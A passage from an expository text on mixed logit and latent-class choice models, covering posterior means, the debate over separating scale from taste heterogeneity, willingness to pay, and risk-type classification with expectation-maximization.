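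That reading explains why posterior means vary less than the weights themselves. Suppose that everyone faces the same questions, and sort the population into groups of households that give the same answers. Each group's posterior mean is the group's average weight. A household's deviation from the population mean then has two parts, the deviation of its group's average from the population mean and its own deviation from the group's average. If we square the total and average it over the population, the cross-term vanishes, because the households' own deviations average to zero within every group. What remains is the law of total variance:

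between-person variance = variance of posterior means + average posterior variance

The second term would be zero only if the answers revealed everybody's weights exactly. In the electricity survey, it is far from zero:

| Attribute | Standard deviation in the population | Standard deviation of posterior means | Share of variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract length | 0.38 | 0.32 | 70% |
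| Local utility | 1.56 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Well-known company | 0.95 | 0.67 | 49% |
| Time-of-day rates | 2.57 | 2.27 | 78% |
| Seasonal rates | 2.13 | 1.71 | 64% |

Posterior means based on eleven choices thus capture about half of the variance in the weight on a well-known company and about three quarters of the variance in the weight on time-of-day rates. The missing variance matters most for minority tastes. For example, the population distribution implies that 5% of households prefer an unfamiliar company to a well-known one, but if the posterior means are roughly normal, only about 1% of them fall below zero.

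Revelt and Train used simulated customers to find out how quickly more choices close the gap. They created 50 data sets of 300 customers each, with two weights that varied across people with a variance of 1, and computed the posterior means from the true population distribution. The results below average over the two weights:

| Choices per person | Standard deviation of posterior means | Share of variance captured | Average distance from the true weight |
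|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 17% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 68% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 79% | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.24 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten choices, and the next forty add only 22 percentage points. Revelt and Train warn that the standard deviation of the posterior means exaggerates how much the researcher has learned. After one choice, this standard deviation has reached 41% of its full value, while the average error has fallen by only a tenth.

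### Two checks on the estimates

If the model is correct, the individual distributions should average out to the population distribution. The share of households that give the answers y is then P(y | θ), and the average over all possible sequences of answers is

Σ P(y | θ) · h(β | y, θ) = Σ P(y | β) · g(β | θ) = g(β | θ)

The last step holds because, for any β, the probabilities of all possible sequences add up to one. Revelt and Train compared the two sides and found that the means and standard deviations agreed closely, which they took as a sign that the model had no serious specification error.

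For normal distributions, however, maximum likelihood produces this agreement almost automatically. At the maximum, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the population mean m is zero. That slope is the sum over households of (posterior mean − m) / B, where B is the between-person variance. The estimate of m must therefore equal the average of the posterior means, apart from simulation error, even if the true distribution is far from normal. The same argument applied to B shows that the variances must also agree. Only a difference in shape, such as skew in the averaged posterior distribution when the model assumes symmetry, could be evidence against the model.

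Revelt and Train did find a discrepancy when they repeated the exercise allowing for uncertainty about θ. In the all-normal version, the average weight on time-of-day rates moved from −8.3 to −9.2, which is also the mean in the better-fitting log-normal version. They suspected that the normal distribution was wrong for this attribute, but said they did not understand why the discrepancy had not appeared with the point estimates of θ. The slope condition explains this for the all-normal version, since the means have to match at the point estimates.

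In a second, more demanding check, Revelt and Train used the version with log-normal rates to predict each household's last choice, which had been left out of the estimation. The model gave the chosen supplier an average probability of 0.35 using the population distribution alone and 0.52 using the household's earlier choices as well, compared with 0.25 for a random guess. The earlier choices raised the probability for 266 households, by an average of 0.27, and lowered it for 95, by an average of 0.12. If the estimated variance had been only estimation noise, earlier choices would not have helped to predict the last one. The improvement is therefore good evidence of differences between households that last at least for one survey session.

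### Tastes that change from one question to the next

The product in the likelihood uses the same β for every question. Revelt and Train thought this reasonable because respondents answered all the questions in one sitting. But Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity*, cite Hess and Rose's argument that preferences can change even during a survey, for instance because people who are still learning the task consider only some of the attributes.

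A more general model gives person n a separate weight for each question:

β(n, t) = β(n) + w(n, t)

where β(n) is the person's usual weight and w is a temporary deviation. To compute the likelihood, one averages the logit probability over w within each question, multiplies the results across questions, and then averages over people. The difficulty is that w looks much like ε, since both make a person's choices less predictable. They differ in that a deviation in the weight on the local utility has no effect when none of the suppliers is the local utility, while ε affects every question. A researcher who wants to separate them must rely on how the unpredictability changes with the attributes on offer.

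Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, tested several estimation methods in more than 16,000 runs on simulated data with 31 patterns of taste variation. When tastes differed only between people, all the methods found the variation if the sample was large enough. When tastes also changed from question to question, only the method that needed the most computation separated the two sources adequately, and it took a very long time to run. Hess and Train concluded that random-coefficient models may need more data than researchers commonly assume.

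Becker and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring the temporary changes in taste. They simulated 2,000 people who each answered eight questions about buying a car. In the most extreme of their main scenarios, the weights on a large car and on an electric car varied twice as much from question to question as between people. The standard model, which assumes fixed tastes, underestimated the between-person standard deviation by 10% for large cars and overestimated it by 13% for electric cars. Most of the temporary variation ended up in the error term, whose estimated size grew by almost half compared with the scenario without temporary changes. In this experiment, then, unstable tastes did not make people's preferences look much more varied than they were.

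The general model recovered both kinds of variation well in the extreme scenario, but it was less reliable when temporary changes were small or absent. When they were small, it underestimated their standard deviation for electric cars by a quarter. When there were none, it estimated a standard deviation of 0.16, which was significantly different from zero by a conventional test, although Becker and colleagues noticed that the estimation had not converged. A likelihood ratio test correctly favoured the simpler model.

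Hess and van Cranenburgh worry more about the opposite error, that the model may overstate how much tastes differ. A person's choices may resemble one another more closely than stable tastes of the assumed form would imply, for example because of habit. The standard model can reproduce this extra resemblance only by widening the population distribution of tastes. In one of their data sets, which recorded actual choices with a median of 23 per person, the random-coefficient model's log-likelihood was 986 points higher than that of a logit with the same weights for everybody. But for people outside the sample, it gave the chosen options an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for the simple logit. If the model is correct and the sample is large, allowing tastes to differ should not make such predictions worse.

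When Hess and van Cranenburgh shortened the records, the disadvantage disappeared somewhere between ten and fifteen choices per person. The random-coefficient model also predicted better than the simple logit once it could use a person's own earlier choices, as Revelt and Train's model did. A model can therefore predict a known household's next choice well even if its estimate of the population variance is too large.

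### When sensitivity to price also varies

The electricity estimates also assume that all households care equally about price. Revelt and Train made this assumption because models in which every weight varies tend to be unstable, and because a price weight close to zero implies that a household would pay absurd amounts for any other attribute. Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, dropped the assumption for the same 361 households. They let all six weights vary, with normal distributions and a full set of correlations.

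The posterior means for time-of-day rates now had a standard deviation of 6.6, almost three times the 2.3 in Revelt and Train's normal version. Their correlation with the posterior means for price was 0.90. This is expected because a household that reacts strongly to prices should also react strongly to a plan whose main feature is its prices. Differences in scale, which multiplies all the weights, would also produce such a correlation. Removing the part that moves with the price weight leaves a standard deviation of about 2.9. Most of the additional diversity is therefore a single difference between households that shows up in several weights.

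Letting the price weight vary across households improved the predictions. When Huber and Train predicted each household's last choice from its posterior means, the supplier it picked had an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.56 in Revelt and Train's best-fitting version. The models differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a common price weight had hidden real differences between households. A drawback of using a normal distribution for the price weight is that it implies some households prefer to pay more.

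Huber and Train set out mainly to compare two estimation methods. The classical method is the simulated maximum likelihood described above, which finds the best θ and then computes each household's posterior mean. The Bayesian method starts with a prior for θ and repeatedly draws θ and all the households' weights in turn, so that uncertainty about θ carries through to the individual estimates. Across households, the two sets of posterior means had correlations between 0.975 and 0.988. The Bayesian weights were slightly larger overall, by about 7% for price. The classical estimates correctly predicted 261 of the 361 last choices and the Bayesian ones 256. *Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models* (2017), a replication study, points out that the belief that the two kinds of estimates are similar rested mainly on this one data set, and extends the comparison.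 Agreement between the methods is not evidence that the model is right, because both assume the same distribution of tastes and the same choice rule.

### Posterior means treated as data

Many researchers treat posterior means as direct observations of each person's tastes. Sarrias (2020), in *Individual-specific posterior distributions from Mixed Logit models*, found published studies that do this with very few choices per person and no check on reliability. He also criticises the common argument that posterior means are more plausible because weights with the wrong sign disappear. Shrinkage would remove some wrong signs even if people really had such preferences. An error in the assumed population distribution can also carry over into the individual estimates.

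Revelt and Train describe the first customer in their data set, whose posterior mean for contract length was 0.20, as someone who wants a long-term contract. But the average posterior standard deviation for this attribute was about 0.21. For a customer with that much uncertainty, there is about one chance in six that the true weight is negative and he would prefer a short contract. Revelt also sorted the households into five clusters by their posterior means, as possible targets for marketing.

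Clusters of posterior means can reflect the questions people were asked more than differences in their preferences. Woerman's slides give an example using the heating systems of 250 Californian households, with one observed choice each. The model assumes that the weight on air conditioning follows a single bell curve, and estimates its mean at 10.9 and its standard deviation at 4.5. The posterior means fall into two groups, one around 12 for households whose system includes air conditioning and one around 4.4 for households whose system does not. These groups arise entirely because each household made only one choice, though a histogram would suggest two distinct types of consumer. The standard error of the estimated standard deviation is 3.6, so the data do not even rule out that all households have the same taste for air conditioning.

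Shrinkage also reduces the estimated differences between known groups. Suppose owners and renters differ by 1 in their average weight on a well-known company, but the model assumes one population distribution for both. In the electricity survey, where the posterior means capture about half the variance in this weight, the averages of the two groups' posterior means would differ by only about 0.5. Revelt and Train recommend including such characteristics in the model, so that the population mean can differ between owners and renters. Each household's estimate then shrinks towards the mean of its own group, and the researcher can test the difference directly.

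## Ten choice experiments and the dispute over taste and consistency

When Huber and Train let the weight on price vary across households, most of the extra variation they found came from a single difference between households that shifted several weights together. Households with large weights may care more about every listed attribute, or they may have ordinary tastes and follow the attributes more consistently. Choice researchers have argued since the 2000s over whether a model can separate these two explanations.

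Suppose Anna gives a weight of 1 to each unit of sweetness in a drink and 2 to each dollar saved, while Ben gives them weights of 2 and 4. Both would pay 50 cents for an extra unit of sweetness, because 1/2 equals 2/4. If a drink that is one unit sweeter costs 50 cents more than the other drink, each of them picks it half the time. If the two drinks cost the same, Anna picks the sweeter one 73% of the time and Ben 88%. If the sweeter one costs a dollar more, Anna picks it 27% of the time and Ben 12%. Ben may want both sweetness and money twice as much as Anna does, or he may have the same tastes and be half as affected by factors the researcher did not record.

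To write this down, let a be a person's taste weights and s the person's scale:

u(i) = a · x(i) + ε(i) / s

A large s makes the unrecorded influences small. Multiplying every option's utility by s does not change which option comes out on top, so the same choices follow from

u(i) = (s · a) · x(i) + ε(i)

The weight that a logit model estimates is therefore the product β = s · a.

### The case for consistency

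The marketing researcher Jordan Louviere has argued since the late 1990s that much of the apparent variation in taste is variation in scale. Standard models give ε the same size for everyone, so when some respondents read each question carefully and others hurry, the difference can only appear in the weights. Louviere and his colleagues also ran experiments with enough questions to fit a separate model to each person. The weights did not follow a bell curve, and one person's list of weights often looked roughly like a multiple of another's.

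Letting scale vary across people also adds only one parameter, whereas normally distributed tastes for ten attributes require 55 variances and covariances.

Scale cannot be the only difference between people in the electricity survey, because nearly a third of the households preferred longer contracts while the others preferred shorter ones, and a positive multiplier cannot reverse a preference. If people differed only in scale, they would all agree on which attributes are good and which are bad, and the standard deviation of every weight would be the same fraction of its mean. A more plausible claim is that scale accounts for a large part of the variation, in addition to real differences in taste.

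Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model that contains both. Louviere was one of the authors, and *Marketing Science* published the paper in 2010. The weights of person n are

β(n) = s(n) · m + γ · d(n) + (1 − γ) · s(n) · d(n)

Here m is the population mean, d(n) is the person's own deviation in taste, which follows a normal distribution around zero, and s(n) is the person's scale:

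s(n) = exp(τ · z(n) − τ²/2)

where z(n) is a standard normal draw. This makes the scale positive, with a mean of 1, and τ controls how much it varies. The parameter γ (unrelated to the discount factor above) lies between 0 and 1 and determines whether scale also multiplies the deviation. For a person with m = 1, d = 0.5 and s = 2, the weight is 3 if γ is 0 and 2.5 if γ is 1. Setting τ to zero gives the random-coefficient logit with normal tastes, and removing the deviations d(n) leaves a model in which people differ only in scale.

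### The ten experiments

Fiebig and colleagues fitted these models to ten surveys of hypothetical choices. They compared the models mainly by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus ln(N) for each parameter, where N is the number of choices. A lower BIC is better. In the smaller Tay-Sachs survey, with 3,360 choices, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 4.1 to lower the BIC.

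The last column below gives the improvement in log-likelihood from adding scale alone to a simple logit, as a share of the improvement from adding every kind of difference. In the first survey, for example, the log-likelihood is −3,717 for the simple logit, −3,223 with scale alone and −2,480 with every kind of difference, so the share is 494/1,237, or 40%.

| Survey | People | Choices each | Best model by BIC | Share from scale alone |
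|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay-Sachs and cystic fibrosis tests, Jewish sample | 210 | 16 | Scale and correlated tastes | 40% |
| The same tests, general population | 261 | 16 | Scale and correlated tastes | 62% |
| Mobile phones | 493 | 8 | Scale and varying constants | 71% |
| Pizza delivery A | 178 | 16 | Scale and independent tastes | 23% |
| Holidays A | 331 | 16 | Scale and independent tastes | 17% |
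| Pap smear tests | 79 | 32 | Scale and independent tastes | 66% |
| Pizza delivery B | 328 | 32 | Scale and independent tastes | 13% |
| Holidays B | 683 | 32 | Scale and independent tastes | 22% |
| Charge cards A | 827 | 4 | Scale and varying constants | 22% |
| Charge cards B | 827 | 4 | Scale and varying constants | 21% |

A model with a scale term ranked first in every survey. In the first survey τ was 0.45, so a person at the 90th percentile of scale has weights 1.57 times the average and a person at the 10th percentile has weights 0.54 times the average. On the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters less, ordinary random coefficients did better in the two charge card surveys, but only by 2 and 4 points.

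The result for the charge cards is weaker than the table suggests. The "constants" are people's general tastes for a type of card, apart from its fees and features, and in the winning model they vary across people without being multiplied by scale. With fixed constants, adding scale achieves only about a fifth of the possible improvement, and letting the constants vary raises that share to 95%. Fiebig and colleagues did not fit a model with varying constants and no scale term, so we can't tell from their comparison how much of the winning model's improvement comes from scale.

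Fiebig and colleagues looked most closely at individuals in the Pizza delivery B survey. They ranked its 328 respondents by how well the ordinary random-coefficient logit fitted their answers. In the best-fitting third, 22 people chose fresher ingredients every time the services differed in freshness, and 18 always chose the lower price. In the worst-fitting third, many people's answers were harder to predict than a coin toss. Simple logits fitted separately to each group gave large weights for the best-fitting third, medium weights for the middle third and weights near zero for the worst-fitting third.

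Normally distributed tastes are unlikely to produce the third group. If each of the 16 weights independently had a one-in-five chance of being close to zero, all 16 would be close to zero for about one person in 150 billion, whereas a single low value of s can make them all small at once. Some of the gradient would appear even if everyone were equally consistent, because ranking people by fit groups together those whose answers fit poorly by chance. The most consistent people also differ in their tastes, since some attend only to freshness and others only to price. The share from scale alone is lower for this survey than for any other in the table.

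The three medical surveys and the mobile phone experiment have the highest shares. Fiebig and colleagues suggest that people answer less evenly when the options are hard to understand. However, the researchers had little success explaining scale with the number of attributes and options, or with what they knew about the respondents.

They also checked by simulation whether BIC can detect differences in scale. In 40 artificial data sets without such differences, BIC wrongly selected a model with them in only 5. But tastes in all 40 were normally distributed, so the test cannot show how often BIC makes this mistake when everyone is equally consistent and tastes follow some other distribution.

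### Why choices reveal only the product

Hess and Rose's objection in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* centers on that possibility. Only the distribution of the product s · a affects the choices. Multiplying a log-normal scale by normal tastes gives a product whose distribution is skewed and has long tails. If that distribution fits better than a normal distribution, the reason may be its shape alone.

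Hess and Rose's example uses 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in a Danish survey. Each choice was between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. With normal, correlated weights, adding a scale term raised the log-likelihood by 307 points, which earlier studies would have taken as strong evidence of differences in consistency. Hess and Rose then gave the weights log-normal distributions. The product of two log-normal variables is also log-normal, so a scale term could not change the shape of these distributions. Adding one raised the log-likelihood by only 3 points, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error. The log-normal weights without a scale term also fitted 21 points better than the normal weights with one.

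Taking logarithms shows where the ambiguity lies. Since ln β = ln s + ln a, differences in scale add the same amount to the variance of every log weight and to the covariance of every pair. With two attributes, the choices determine two variances and one covariance. A model with separate scale and correlated tastes needs four numbers to describe them. The estimates for the log-normal models imply the following:

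| Log-normal model | Log-likelihood | Variance of log time weight due to scale | Median value of an hour | Standard deviation of log value of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tastes, no scale term | −9,463 | 0% | 21 kroner | 2.04 |
| Independent tastes and scale | −9,326 | 95% | 26 kroner | 1.53 |
| Correlated tastes, no scale term | −9,327 | 0% | 26 kroner | 1.55 |
| Correlated tastes and scale | −9,324 | 0.4% | 27 kroner | 1.53 |

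The last three models fit equally well, but consistency accounts for almost all of the variation in the weight on time in one of them and almost none in the other two. Given the variances and covariance in the third row, any share of that variation between 0% and 99% could be due to consistency and the model would still reproduce the choices. The value of time (the weight on time divided by the weight on cost) barely changes.

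Each possible result of estimating scale and taste together can therefore mislead. If only scale appears to vary, that variation may reflect differences in taste that the model did not allow for. If only tastes appear to vary, the correlations between them may reflect differences in scale. If both appear to vary, the model may simply be using a distribution whose shape fits the data better. Hess and Rose add that finding no variation in either would be rare in practice, and could result from distributions that are too restrictive.

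They claim that when both scale and taste vary randomly across people, it is impossible to tell from the choices how much of the variation comes from each. They do not deny that people differ in consistency.

### One correlation with several sources

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, restate the problem in terms of correlations. In their example, customers can buy energy-efficient appliances with a rebate or with cheap financing. Some people respond strongly to any kind of incentive, which makes the weights on rebates and financing positively correlated. Others dislike borrowing and prefer rebates, which pushes the correlation down. Differences in scale push it up, because they enlarge or reduce both weights at once. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would combine all of these effects.

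Some arithmetic shows how far apart the explanations can be. Suppose that each estimated weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.3. Let scale have a mean of 1 and a variance of v, independently of tastes, and let the two taste weights have means of 1, variances of V and a covariance of c. Then

variance of a weight = (1 + v)(1 + V) − 1

covariance of the weights = (1 + v)(1 + c) − 1

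Setting these to 1 and 0.3 leaves v free:

| Variance of scale (v) | Variance of each taste (V) | Correlation between tastes | Correlation between estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.3 |

In the first row, everyone is equally consistent and people who like rebates tend to like financing. In the last row, people who like rebates tend to dislike financing, but large differences in consistency hide this.

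Most applications of the generalized multinomial logit assume that tastes are uncorrelated. Such a model has to fit something like the second row even if the first is true, and it would then give an estimated scale variance of 0.3 in a population where everyone is equally consistent. An ordinary random-coefficient logit with eight weights can estimate 28 separate correlations, and the restricted model replaces them all with one parameter. Hess and Train conclude that this parameter captures as much of the correlation as a single number can, and that a significant estimate is not evidence of differences in scale.

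They also object to leaving the constants unscaled, as Fiebig and colleagues did, because scale by definition multiplies all the weights. Fiebig and colleagues had found in practice that estimates often became extremely large when they scaled the constants. They also argued that people are likely to disagree about whether an intangible feature is good or bad. Leaving the constants unscaled is a reasonable way to model choices, but the multiplier then no longer measures scale.

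### The reply by model comparison

Keane and Wasi, who helped develop the generalized model, reanalyzed ten data sets with a wider set of models. One was a mixture of normals, in which the population consists of several types and tastes follow a separate bell curve within each type. It has no scale parameter and can approximate any distribution. *Comparing Alternative Models of Heterogeneity in Consumer Choice Behavior* (2012), an early version of their paper, reports that the generalized model had the best BIC in four data sets, the mixture in three, and the model in which people differ mainly in scale in three. The published version, Keane and Wasi (2013), compares six models and finds that none dominates. The generalized model and the mixture usually outperform both the normal random-coefficient logit and the latent-class model, as does a version that imposes the expected sign on attributes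 such as price.

This is good evidence that weights, and possibly tastes, often do not follow a bell curve. It does not answer the objection about scale, because the mixture can reproduce the same careful and careless respondents without a separate multiplier. Keane and Wasi (2016), in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?*, acknowledge in a footnote that some readers may prefer to see the generalized model as just another distribution of weights. They are also less enthusiastic about the model than they were in earlier work. For the first pizza survey, the generalized model still has the best BIC, at 2,886 against 2,919 for the mixture and 2,933 for normal tastes. But the mixture does substantially better in two of their three case studies, including one on actual purchases of frozen pizza.

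In many of the ten data sets, Keane and Wasi's tests accepted restrictions on the correlations, so a model does not always need a full set of them. Sometimes the best restriction allowed only the pattern that scale would create. Hess and Train concede that a researcher may use such a model if a test against the full set of correlations supports it on the data at hand. Both models must assume the same shape for the distribution of each weight, or the test will mix differences in shape with differences in correlation. If the restricted model passes, the researcher can conclude only that the correlations look as they would if scale were their only source, and there may have been too little data to reveal any others.

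Better fit may be less valuable than the researchers in this exchange assume. Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, argue that latent-class models have the same weakness in forecasting as the random-coefficient logit.

### Classes of taste and classes of scale

A latent-class model can represent Anna and Ben as two types with weights (1, 2) and (2, 4). A marketing department would probably read these as two segments, although both types make the same trade-offs. In the first pizza survey, Keane and Wasi's latent-class model puts 36% of people in a type that cares greatly about fresh ingredients, 23% in one that cares greatly about hot delivery, and 32% in one with modest weights on everything. This last type is harder to interpret, because its members may be easy to please or may have paid little attention.

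Scale-adjusted latent-class models are meant to deal with this. Each person belongs to one class that determines tastes and another that determines scale. With taste classes (1, 2) and (2, 1) and scale levels of 1 and 2, the possible weights are (1, 2), (2, 4), (2, 1) and (4, 2). The model describes these four combinations with four taste weights and one ratio of scales, whereas an ordinary four-class model needs eight weights. *Discrete choice models* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2016) describes scale-adjusted models as increasingly common.

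Hess and Train's objection applies here too. The adjusted model usually fits better than an ordinary model with two classes, but it has four combinations of weights instead of two. Researchers can also compare it with an ordinary model with four free classes, which is more flexible still. If this comparison shows that the weights are not proportional, scale cannot be the only difference within each taste class. If the weights are proportional, the researcher faces the same question as with Anna and Ben.

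### Ratios, predictions and outside assumptions

Many conclusions do not depend on the answer. Willingness to pay is a ratio of weights, (s · a₁)/(s · a₂) = a₁/a₂, so scale cancels. It also cancels in any other trade-off, such as minutes of travel for a more comfortable seat. Predicted choices do not depend on the answer either, because they use only the product s · a. A researcher can predict that Ben will take the sweeter drink 88% of the time without knowing why his weights are large.

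One can also estimate the distribution of these ratios directly by writing the utility as

u(i) = b · [w · x(i) − price(i)] + ε(i)

where w is the person's willingness to pay for each attribute and b is the weight on price. Anna and Ben have the same w and differ only in b. This form does not remove scale from the model. It collects scale and the value of money in b, and the researcher never has to divide one estimated weight by another.

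Ratios are still sensitive to other mistakes. When Hess and Rose let the Danish travellers differ only in scale, the log-likelihood rose by 1,121 points with one extra parameter, but the estimated value of an hour fell from 38 kroner to 9, far from the 26 or 27 in the better-fitting models. Ignoring correlations can also distort estimates. The log-normal model with independent weights and no scale term overestimated the spread in the value of time, with a standard deviation of 2.04 on the log scale instead of about 1.5.

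Estimates of willingness to pay can be implausibly large when the price weight can be close to zero. In the second pizza survey, where a pizza cost $13 or $17, the random-coefficient logit implies that a fifth of people would pay more than $75 extra for it to arrive steaming hot. In the generalized model, the figure is $1,309. The models' predictions of demand are much more sensible. If one service delivers hot pizza and charges $4 more, their predictions of its market share are 52% and 53%. If the price weight has a normal distribution, the average willingness to pay does not exist. Hess and Train recommend a distribution that keeps the weight away from zero, such as the log-normal.

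Willingness to pay is also not enough to predict how a person will respond to a change. If one of two identical drinks gets an extra unit of sweetness for free, the probability of choosing it rises from 50% to 73% for Anna and to 88% for Ben. Fiebig and colleagues point to a similar gap in the pizza data, where the random-coefficient logit implies that 23% of people would pay a premium of $4 or more for a gourmet pizza but that 39% would choose one at a $4 premium. These figures are compatible because someone who would pay only $3 is more likely to refuse than to accept, but will sometimes accept because of unrecorded influences.

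Other statements, such as "Ben cares more about sweetness than Anna" or "Ben answers more consistently than Anna", require separating scale from taste. The usual way to do this is to assume that everyone values some attribute equally. If a dollar matters as much to Ben as to Anna, his price weight of 4 and hers of 2 mean that his scale is twice hers and their tastes are identical.

How two people compare depends on which attribute is used as the common standard. Suppose Carla has a weight of 2 on sweetness and 2 on price. If money is the standard, she is as consistent as Anna and likes sweetness twice as much. If sweetness is the standard, she is twice as consistent as Anna and cares half as much about money. Her choices fit both descriptions, and under both she would pay a dollar for a unit of sweetness, while Anna would pay 50 cents. Money is a convenient standard but a doubtful one, since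 Keane and Wasi expect the value of an extra dollar to vary from person to person.

Hess and Rose suggest using other evidence about consistency, such as a separate measure of how engaged each respondent was with the survey. If the same scale parameter explains both the choices and the engagement measure, its estimate no longer depends on the choices alone. They warn that the parameter may still pick up something other than consistency.

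How consistently people choose may also depend partly on the survey. Keane and Wasi (2013), in *The Structure of Consumer Taste Heterogeneity in Revealed vs. Stated Preference Data*, compared survey choices about pizza delivery with households' recorded purchases of frozen pizza. People who attended to only one attribute and people who chose almost at random were both much more common in the surveys. A difference in overall scale between the two settings did not explain this. Predicting purchases with weights estimated from a survey therefore assumes that people will be as consistent in the shop as they were on the questionnaire.

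### What the intraclass correlation measures

Stable differences in scale also raise the ICC of the raw weights. Suppose half the population is like Anna and half like Ben. The true weights on sweetness are 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.25, and those on price are 2 and 4, with a variance of 1. If each estimate has a noise variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 for sweetness and 1/1.25 = 0.8 for price. The survey therefore reliably measures individual differences in how strongly choices react to price, even though everyone in this population would pay the same 50 cents for a unit of sweetness.

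The checks described earlier do not catch this. With enough data, a split-half correlation would be positive and a permutation test would find consistent differences, because Anna and Ben do answer differently. A hierarchical model would correctly estimate that the weights vary. The researcher's mistake is to interpret that variance as a difference in preferences.

Whether Anna's low scale reflects a real difference in preferences depends partly on what ε means. If ε stands for lapses of attention, Anna is just less careful. In McFadden's interpretation, ε contains attributes the researcher did not record, and a low scale means that Anna gives those attributes more weight. She might care a great deal about the look of the bottle, for example, which would be a real preference, though not one about sweetness or price.

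Scale can also make stable tastes look unstable. Suppose people's tastes for sweetness have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 and never change, but each person's scale varies between sessions with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, perhaps because people are sometimes tired. The weights in a session then have a variance of 1.25 × 2 − 1 = 1.5, while their covariance between sessions is 1. Even with unlimited choices in each session, the weights from two sessions would have a correlation of only 0.67. Willingness to pay would be the same in both sessions, so it would be perfectly reliable. To measure the stability of tastes, a researcher should therefore estimate the variance of w within and between people in the model above. Dividing one noisy individual weight by another would bring back the problem of price weights close to zero.

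## Risk-taking types found by latent-class models

The types of people that a latent-class model finds may differ only in how consistently they answer, a problem that scale-adjusted classes are meant to solve. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) dealt with it by estimating a separate noise level for every person. They found two types of risk-taker in three experiments with real money, two in Zurich and one in Beijing. Roughly 80% of the participants distorted probabilities in the way prospect theory describes. The other 20% valued lotteries at close to their expected value, the average payoff over many repetitions.

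The model assigned individuals to one or the other of the two groups with probabilities close to one, but a smooth distribution of attitudes to risk can produce groups that look just as distinct.

### Lotteries and probability weights

In their *Supplement to "Risk and Rationality"* (2010), Bruhin and colleagues give the size of each sample:

| Experiment | People | Valuations | Valuations per person |
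|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich 2003 | 179 | 8,906 | 50 |
| Beijing 2005 | 151 | 4,225 | 28 |
| Zurich 2006 | 118 | 4,669 | 40 |

*Rationality on the rise* (Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, 2010) describes the Beijing experiment. Each decision sheet presented a lottery, such as a 50% chance of 20 yuan and otherwise 7 yuan, next to a list of 20 certain amounts between those two payoffs. For each amount, the participant chose between the money and the lottery. The point at which she switched gives her certainty equivalent, the certain amount worth as much to her as the lottery. Half of the lotteries involved losses, which participants could cover from an endowment. At the end, participants drew one low-stake and one high-stake decision at random and received the outcomes of both. They earned 323 yuan on average, almost half of a typical participant's monthly disposable income.

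The model has to predict these certainty equivalents. It values a gain of x at x^α and replaces the probability p of the larger gain with a weight:

w(p) = δ · p^γ / [δ · p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

The certainty equivalent c of a lottery that pays x₁ with probability p and x₂ otherwise then satisfies

c^α = w(p) · x₁^α + (1 − w(p)) · x₂^α

If α, γ and δ are all 1, the certainty equivalent is the expected value. A lower γ means people are less sensitive to differences between mid-range probabilities, and a higher δ means they are more optimistic about gains. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a 5% chance counts as 17% and a 95% chance as 80%. A person with these weights will overvalue unlikely gains and undervalue near-certain ones.

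Each class has its own three parameters for gains and three for losses. A person's answers equal the predictions for her class plus errors, whose variance differs between people and between gains and losses. Because the answers are amounts of money, taste changes their average and inconsistency changes their scatter, which makes the two easier to separate than in a logit. But everyone in a class has the same parameters, so a person whose tastes differ from her class's will look inconsistent even if she answers very precisely.

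### One person's class probabilities

Suppose there are two classes. People in the linear class, 20% of the population, value lotteries at their expected value. The other 80% belong to a distorting class with α = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, close to what Bruhin and colleagues estimated for gains in Zurich when they treated everyone as one class. A participant values three of the Beijing lotteries, each of which pays either 20 or 7 yuan:

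| Chance of 20 yuan | Her answer | Linear class predicts | Distorting class predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 7.65 | 9.22 |
| 50% | 13 | 13.50 | 13.16 |
| 95% | 18 | 19.35 | 17.36 |

If her errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1.5 yuan, the probability of her answers in a class is proportional to

exp(−sum of squared errors / (2 · 1.5²))

The squared errors add up to 3.90 for the linear class and 0.49 for the distorting class, which gives relative likelihoods of 0.42 and 0.90. Multiplying these by the class sizes gives 0.2 · 0.42 = 0.084 and 0.8 · 0.90 ≈ 0.718. Her probability of belonging to the distorting class is therefore 0.718 / (0.084 + 0.718), or about 0.90.

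Most of this confidence comes from the size of the class, since her answers only raise the probability from 0.80 to 0.90. But if she gave 27 answers with the same pattern, the probability would be 0.9997. The number of answers per person thus strongly affects how sharply a model assigns people to classes.

### Expectation-maximization

This calculation took the classes as known, but in practice the researcher has to estimate the classes and everyone's membership together. Maximizing the likelihood directly is difficult because the log-likelihood contains the logarithm of a sum over classes. The problem would be easy if the memberships were known, because the researcher could count the members of each class and fit each class separately. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm replaces the unknown memberships with probabilities and alternates between two steps.

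In the expectation step, it uses the current estimates to compute each person's probability of belonging to each class, as in the example above:

τ(i, c) = π(c) · f(yᵢ | c) / Σ π(k) · f(yᵢ | k)

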